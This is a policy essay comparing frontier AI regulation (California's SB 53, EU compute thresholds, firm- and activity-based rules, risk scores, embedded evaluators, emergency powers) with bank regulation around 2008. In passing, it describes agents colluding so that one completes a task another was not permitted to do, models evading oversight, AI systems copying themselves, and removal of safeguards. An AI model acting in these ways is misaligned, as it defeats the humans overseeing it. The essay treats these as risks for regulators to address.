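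Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally counts as the new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Most modifications use far less. The rule sensibly spares thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but compute is a poor measure of danger, since removing a model's safeguards may take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it.

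Lawmakers could also put duties on other companies in the AI supply chain. CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose obligations only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered auditors and companies that provide computing power. A cloud company can sometimes see who is renting very large amounts of hardware, even when the customer has not told a regulator about its model. Duties on cloud companies would do little about someone running a downloaded model on their own machines.

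The laws also fit teams of AI agents poorly, because the trigger and most of the assessments concern one model at a time. A company might run hundreds of copies of the same model, or combine models from several developers, with one agent assigning work to the others. Kwon and Casper warn that such teams can behave in ways that none of the systems would alone. An agent tested by itself might stop when it lacks permission for a task, but a second agent with different permissions could complete the task for it.

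A developer could test for this under SB 53, because the developer's safety framework has to cover internal use and models that get around oversight. But the law doesn't specifically require tests of agents working together. If all of the agents run on models below 10^26 FLOP, it may not require any assessment of them. Adding up the training compute of every model in a team would not help, because a hundred copies of a model take no more compute to train than one. A rule for teams would have to consider what the agents can do, how many there are and what they have access to.

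### How easily the definitions can change

The usual answer to these objections is that lawmakers always expected to revise the laws. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consult researchers, companies and open-source developers, and judge whether outsiders could verify that a company or model is covered. Kaplan's disclosure came just early enough for the first review to consider it.

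The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues for this approach. The foundation, which favors limited regulation, supports confining the law to the most powerful models but says its value will depend on whether California keeps the definition of "frontier" up to date. A narrow law is easier to enforce and spares companies that pose little risk, but someone has to notice when the risk moves outside its scope and change the law quickly enough.

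But the department can only make recommendations. According to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Late amendments removed that power and replaced it with the yearly report to the legislature. The legislature would then have to pass another law, which could take many months and would give companies a chance to lobby against it. The European Commission has more freedom because the AI Act lets it adjust the 10^25 threshold without a new act and designate individual models in the meantime.

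The legislature's caution is understandable. Whoever controls the definition decides which companies bear the costs, and elected representatives may not want to leave that choice to one official. A company also needs to know what rules will apply before it starts an expensive training run. But yearly recommendations are slow for a technology in which the compute needed for a given ability can fall severalfold in a year.

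California is already considering changes that go beyond the definitions. On November 18, 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations from a state review (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would examine models during training and development and at deployment. The state could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

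Testing during development would address the problem of internal models more directly than the current system of summaries. Standards for all companies would make the compute and revenue tests less important, but could revive Sacks's objection in a stronger form unless the requirements varied with the risk. The recommendations are not law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

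Congress could also affect California's definitions without overriding them. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, where that is consistent with the act's purposes. If Congress adopted the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's bill, the department would probably have to recommend lowering the state's threshold.

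## Where the comparison between finance and AI holds, and which remedies carry over

Two works draw on finance to suggest how to regulate AI. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, calls the problem "structurally analogous" to the one bank regulators faced before 2008. Mehta mainly argues that those regulators examined one bank at a time and missed risks building up across the system, and that AI oversight now examines one model at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use finance as a model for rules that apply to a whole company.

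Neither work addresses whether AI activity is moving outside the regulatory perimeter as banking did. That comparison is an inference from the two histories, and it holds better for some features than others.

### The same activity in another legal form

Money market fund shares and overnight repos did much of what bank deposits do but were not legally deposits. The AI equivalent is an ability that the law covers in one system but not in another. California's compute threshold allows this because a newer model can match an older one with less compute and therefore not count as a frontier model.

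A large AI developer can be subject to SB 53 while some of its best models are not. The closest match in finance is the conduit, which a supervised bank set up outside the regulatory perimeter. The similarity is fairly encouraging, because regulators could have prevented much of the conduit problem by changing the rules for banks they already supervised. Start-ups and people who modify open-weight models are more like the investment banks, since no covered company is responsible for what they do.

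The parallel is weaker in defining what to regulate. A regulator can look for maturity transformation on any balance sheet, but nobody has an equally clear definition of a dangerous AI system. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the nature of the dangerous properties "murky and contested." They also warn that a law applying only after a company found such a property in its models would give the company a reason not to look for one.

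### Did AI activity move to avoid the rules?

Bank rules caused some of the growth of shadow banking. Conduits are the clearest case, since most were worth setting up only because they reduced the capital that banks had to hold.

AI developers have good reasons to reduce training compute and use new models internally, even without any law to avoid. At $2 an hour for each chip, a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations costs roughly $280 million, so a method that halves the compute saves about $140 million. By comparison, the largest fine under the main part of SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Companies also have to test new models before releasing them, and they use them internally to speed up research.

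The timing also suggests technical causes. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, got better results by using more computing power on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and other companies soon copied the approach. Training compute had become a worse guide to ability a year before California passed SB 53.

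Both works predict that companies will be tempted to keep models just below a threshold, but neither gives an example of a company that has done so. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a company that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations to avoid the law looks just like one that stops there to save money.

The causes therefore seem to be mainly technical and commercial, which weakens the parallel with finance. Relaxing a rule should bring back some of the firms that moved to escape it, but lawmakers should expect a gap caused by better methods to keep growing even if every company obeys the law in good faith. Avoidance could still become important later. American law now mostly requires developers to publish and report information, and a law that could delay a model by several months would give them a much stronger reason to stay outside its scope.

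### Missing data and separate supervision

Before 2008 nobody had collected complete figures on repo lending, whereas in AI the developers have much of the important data but outsiders don't. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a lot, though by less than a factor of two. A private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public version was consistent with the private one but gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to two.

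This gap should be easier to close than the one in repo data, because a law could require companies to report figures they already have. The obstacle is confidentiality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

The other shared weakness is that supervisors look at firms separately. Before 2008, no agency was responsible for the whole chain from a mortgage to the money market fund that helped finance it. Mehta's AI example is a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Someone might discover one in a single company's model and find that it also works on similar systems elsewhere, before any company can respond through its own review. Developers may also share training data, cloud providers, software tools and safety tests, so a flaw in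 one of these could affect several developers at once.

There is less evidence that trouble spreads from one AI company to others than there was for banks and funds. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. That suggests the companies share weaknesses, but not that one company's problems cause problems at others. Mehta acknowledges that nobody can yet measure such connections in AI, and that measuring them in banking took decades of regulatory reporting.

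### What finance had that AI lacks

Diamond and Dybvig published their model of bank runs 24 years before the run of 2007. Officials failed to apply it to the right markets, but they knew what a run was, and deposit insurance had been working for decades. AI has no comparable theory of how a system would cause a catastrophe or what the warning signs would be. Even good access to data doesn't replace such a theory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive confidential evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about what to make of it.

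AI also has no equivalent of a central bank. The Fed could help stop a run by making promises that creditors believed. Mehta points out that no similar tool exists once a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, has spread. A promise would not recover a stolen model or stop an AI system from copying itself, because neither problem depends on public confidence.

Some AI harms would also be impossible to reverse. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it, or undo the deaths from a biological attack. By contrast, investors in the Reserve Primary Fund eventually got back about 99 percent of their money, and borrowers repaid the Fed's emergency loans. The financial crisis still did lasting damage to people who lost homes and jobs, so the difference is one of degree. Other AI failures are easier to contain, because a company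 can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers.

The emergency rescues of 2008 are therefore a poor guide for AI. Oversight has to rely more on precautions, although officials know less about what they are trying to prevent. They may also have less time. Mehta notes that AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, while a credit boom usually takes years.

### Regulating by firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make a company's size the trigger instead of a model's training compute. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave the duties open but mention, as one possibility, a regular report on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems the company is training, storing or using.

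They contrast banks with drug companies. A drug that has already shipped seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. They think an AI developer is more like the bank, because much of the danger depends on how the company runs its systems. For example, a company might have a powerful agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two could be dangerous together, and a rule that requires examining models one by one could miss this.

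This approach would close several known gaps by covering a large developer's models whether they used 10^25 or 10^27 operations, and whether or not the company had released them. A test based on spending would also catch well-funded start-ups that California's revenue test can miss. Because the law would set the threshold, regulators wouldn't have to designate companies one at a time, a power American officials have not used on a financial company since 2014. Mehta proposes designating "systemically important" AI companies, but recognizes that the use of designation in finance has shifted with politics.

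One objection is that a company could split its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers any such trick would be obvious. Finance gives some reason to doubt that noticing a trick is enough to stop it. Bank regulators knew about Citigroup's conduits, but the rules allowed the bank to keep nearly all of the conduits' assets off its balance sheet.

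The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend well below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million in chip rental, so a company could afford many such runs without coming close to the threshold. Regulating by firm works well while the danger is concentrated in a few companies. The bank safeguards of the 1930s also worked well while the danger was concentrated in banks, but they did not prevent the run on shadow banks in 2007–2008.

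### Regulating by activity

An activity-based rule applies to anyone who does a certain thing, whatever kind of company they are. The IMF illustrates the difference with a grid of three types of financial firm and four activities. In the version below, one rule covers everything that firm type 2 does, and another covers activity 3 wherever it takes place:

| | Firm type 1 | Firm type 2 | Firm type 3 |
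|---|---|---|---|
| Activity 1 | Neither rule | Firm rule | Neither rule |
| Activity 2 | Neither rule | Firm rule | Neither rule |
| Activity 3 | Activity rule | Both rules | Activity rule |
| Activity 4 | Neither rule | Firm rule | Neither rule |

If activity 3 moves from firm type 2 to firm type 1, the firm rule no longer covers it, but the activity rule still does. If firms switch from activity 3 to activity 2 and get much the same economic result, the activity rule no longer applies, and the firm rule covers the new activity only at firm type 2. Together the two rules cover six of the twelve combinations of firm type and activity, so using both helps, but regulators still need to choose the right firms and activities.

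In AI, a firm rule might cover developers that spend over $1 billion a year, and an activity rule might cover anyone who runs large teams of agents with access to outside networks. Some hypothetical cases show what each would miss:

| Case | Firm rule | Activity rule |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer runs teams of agents for its own research | Applies | Applies |
| A large developer trains a powerful model but gives it no outside access | Applies | Does not apply |
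| A small company runs large teams of agents on a downloaded model | Does not apply | Applies |
| A small company removes the safeguards from a downloaded model | Does not apply | Does not apply |

An activity rule is the better way to reach small companies and modified open-weight models, but it is hard to describe the activity well enough in advance. A narrow description lets people avoid the rule by doing something similar, while a broad one covers many people who pose no danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have regulated the use of AI in important decisions about consumers and workers. On their reading, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the effects of the algorithm that decided who saw the advertisement.

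For now, regulating firms carries over better than regulating activities, because large developers build many of the systems that current laws miss. Activity rules would be most useful for a few narrow activities that lawmakers can describe precisely, such as renting out very large amounts of computing power.

### Sector-wide buffers

After 2008, the international agreement Basel III strengthened the rules on how much capital banks must hold against risky assets. It also added a capital buffer that regulators can increase when lending is growing unusually fast. Mehta proposes similar rules for AI systems that developers use internally. A company with a riskier system would have to test it more, limit its access to networks or expand its use more slowly. These requirements would tighten when capabilities were rising quickly across the industry.

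Mehta would also have companies and researchers report dangerous findings to a government office, which would look for patterns across companies and send each report to specialists with a response plan ready. This part of the proposal addresses the problem of separate supervision most directly, and it could work without the buffers.

The buffers depend mainly on a measure of how much damage a system could do:

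score = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the model's training compute. *A* is its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* is its reach, or how many users and other systems it could affect, on a similar scale where 1 is the most widely deployed model.

Mehta's example is a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. About 400 researchers use it, and it can write to a system that feeds other software. With an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15, it scores 3.15 × 10^25. But the company has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, so the regulator uses the high end of the plausible ranges, 0.85 and 0.25, and gets about 6.4 × 10^25. This score puts the agent in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. The rule is useful because a company that reveals less faces tighter requirements.

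Changing the inputs to the original calculation shows some weaknesses. The floor of 0.05 in the last row is an illustrative figure:

| System | *C* | *A* | *R* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta's research agent | 3 × 10^26 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 3.15 × 10^25 |
| An equally capable agent trained with a third of the compute | 1 × 10^26 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| The original agent after another company builds one twice as autonomous as today's leader | 3 × 10^26 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.58 × 10^25 |
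| The original agent, completely isolated | 3 × 10^26 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| The isolated agent with a minimum reach of 0.05 | 3 × 10^26 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The second row has the same problem as California's threshold. A company that trains its models more efficiently gets a lower score for a system that can do just as much harm. Mehta calls *C* "effective" compute, which could include an adjustment for better methods, but the example uses the figure the company discloses. To make the adjustment, a regulator would have to know how efficient each company's methods are, which is among the information companies guard most closely.

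The third row shows a drawback of measuring autonomy against the leading system. The agent's score halves because a competitor has advanced, although the agent is no safer. Mehta defends the moving scale as a way to keep up with the industry.

An isolated system scores zero because the score is multiplied by reach. But isolation can fail, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and an isolated model can quickly become dangerous if someone connects it to other systems. Mehta would therefore set a minimum reach for any model above a capability threshold, and recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes. The minimum is necessary, but regulators would then need a separate measure of capability, even though the compute figure was supposed to approximate it.

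Two other measures partly make up for this. One counts hours of safety testing and gives less weight to hours from testers who are not independent or have limited access. In the example, 1,680 hours count as 588, short of the required 1,000. The other measures how consistently the system behaves safely under pressure. Companies would still have reasons to manipulate all three scores, just as banks chose favorable assumptions when calculating their own capital requirements. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables and outside audits in response.

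The strongest objection is that these buffers would not work like bank capital, which absorbs a loss even if nobody foresaw its cause. More testing can only make some failures less likely. Mehta accepts that AI capability has no balance sheet to audit and that the scores could give false assurance, and wants to pilot them first. That seems right, since the scores might help a regulator decide which systems to examine but are not yet reliable enough to determine how safe a system has to be.

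### Supervisors inside the company

A bank can prepare more easily for a scheduled examination than for an examiner who works with it all year, can ask for documents at any time and hears about decisions as managers make them. Year-round supervision also makes sense for AI developers, because their internal systems can change a great deal between formal assessments. METR had already tried assessing whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether companies' internal AI agents could start operating without human knowledge or permission, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of at each public release.

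In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, citing the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. In October the company announced that METR's access had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require some redactions.

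The first results show both the value and the limits of this access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This public disagreement is good evidence that METR could reach its own conclusions. However, in METR's separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

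Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of the arrangement, answers no to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

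The most important difference from banking is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. The examiner's agency can also order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings. Staffing differs too. In 2014 the Fed assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

OpenAI's version gives evaluators less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that the company signed agreements with METR and three other organizations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive,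 Sam Altman, had promised.

All of this is voluntary. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House that is also voluntary and includes independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, noting that the company calling for restraint is also winning the commercial race.

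The SEC's program for investment banks was also voluntary, and the agency's chairman concluded after the crisis that it had failed for that reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants a federal law with five elements: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, speed limits on AI systems' role in building their successors, and measures to pace the frontier. A law could stop companies from withdrawing evaluators' access and give a public agency the power to act on what the evaluators find.

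Even a compulsory program would not be enough by itself. Close attention from supervisors did not save Bear Stearns or Silicon Valley Bank. Supervisors inside a company can make sure someone outside it knows about a problem early, but they also need to recognize which problems matter and have the authority to make the company fix them.

### Reserve powers

Section 13(3) was useful in 2008 because its wording was broad enough to cover firms Congress had not had in mind. A similar power for AI might let officials order any company to stop training or using a system that posed an immediate danger, however much compute was used to train it. In June 2026 Amodei said the government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also called for mandatory tests of risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.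 California's recent review also recommended an emergency shutdown power.

A reserve power is attractive because lawmakers don't have to predict where the danger will appear. But an order to stop would do less than the Fed's loans did, because it would only work on a system that the company still controlled, not on copies of an open-weight model or an AI system that had already spread. Officials would have to issue the order early, while the evidence was still uncertain, and a mistake could cost a company a great deal. They would also have to know that the system existed, so the power would be of little use without good reporting or supervisors inside the company.

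The main objection is the risk of abuse. Mehta warns that a government office with power over AI developers could use safety rules to spy on them, demand secret access to their systems or punish companies that had fallen out of political favor. Even well-meant discretion can create uncertainty, as it did in 2008, when investment banks' lenders had to guess which firms the Fed would save. To restrain an overpowerful regulator, Mehta proposes remedies including court review, strict limits on how it uses companies' data, and laws that expire unless the legislature renews them. Stop orders could have similar limits. For example, each one could lapse after a few weeks unless a court extended it.

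Congress dealt with a similar worry about the Fed by banning emergency loans to single companies. That limit would not work for AI, because a dangerous system may well belong to only one company.

The United States also lacks an agency ready to use such a power. Mehta would have two parts of the Commerce Department receive and check reports, one that handles export controls and one that evaluates AI models, but neither can require companies to report AI incidents without a new law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, even if the White House is unenthusiastic.

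A federal law could also stop states from setting stricter rules. Amodei opposes this for most areas of AI safety, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports him on this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A single national standard would be simpler for companies to follow, but if Congress chose a poor trigger and barred the states from acting, nobody else in the country could correct it.
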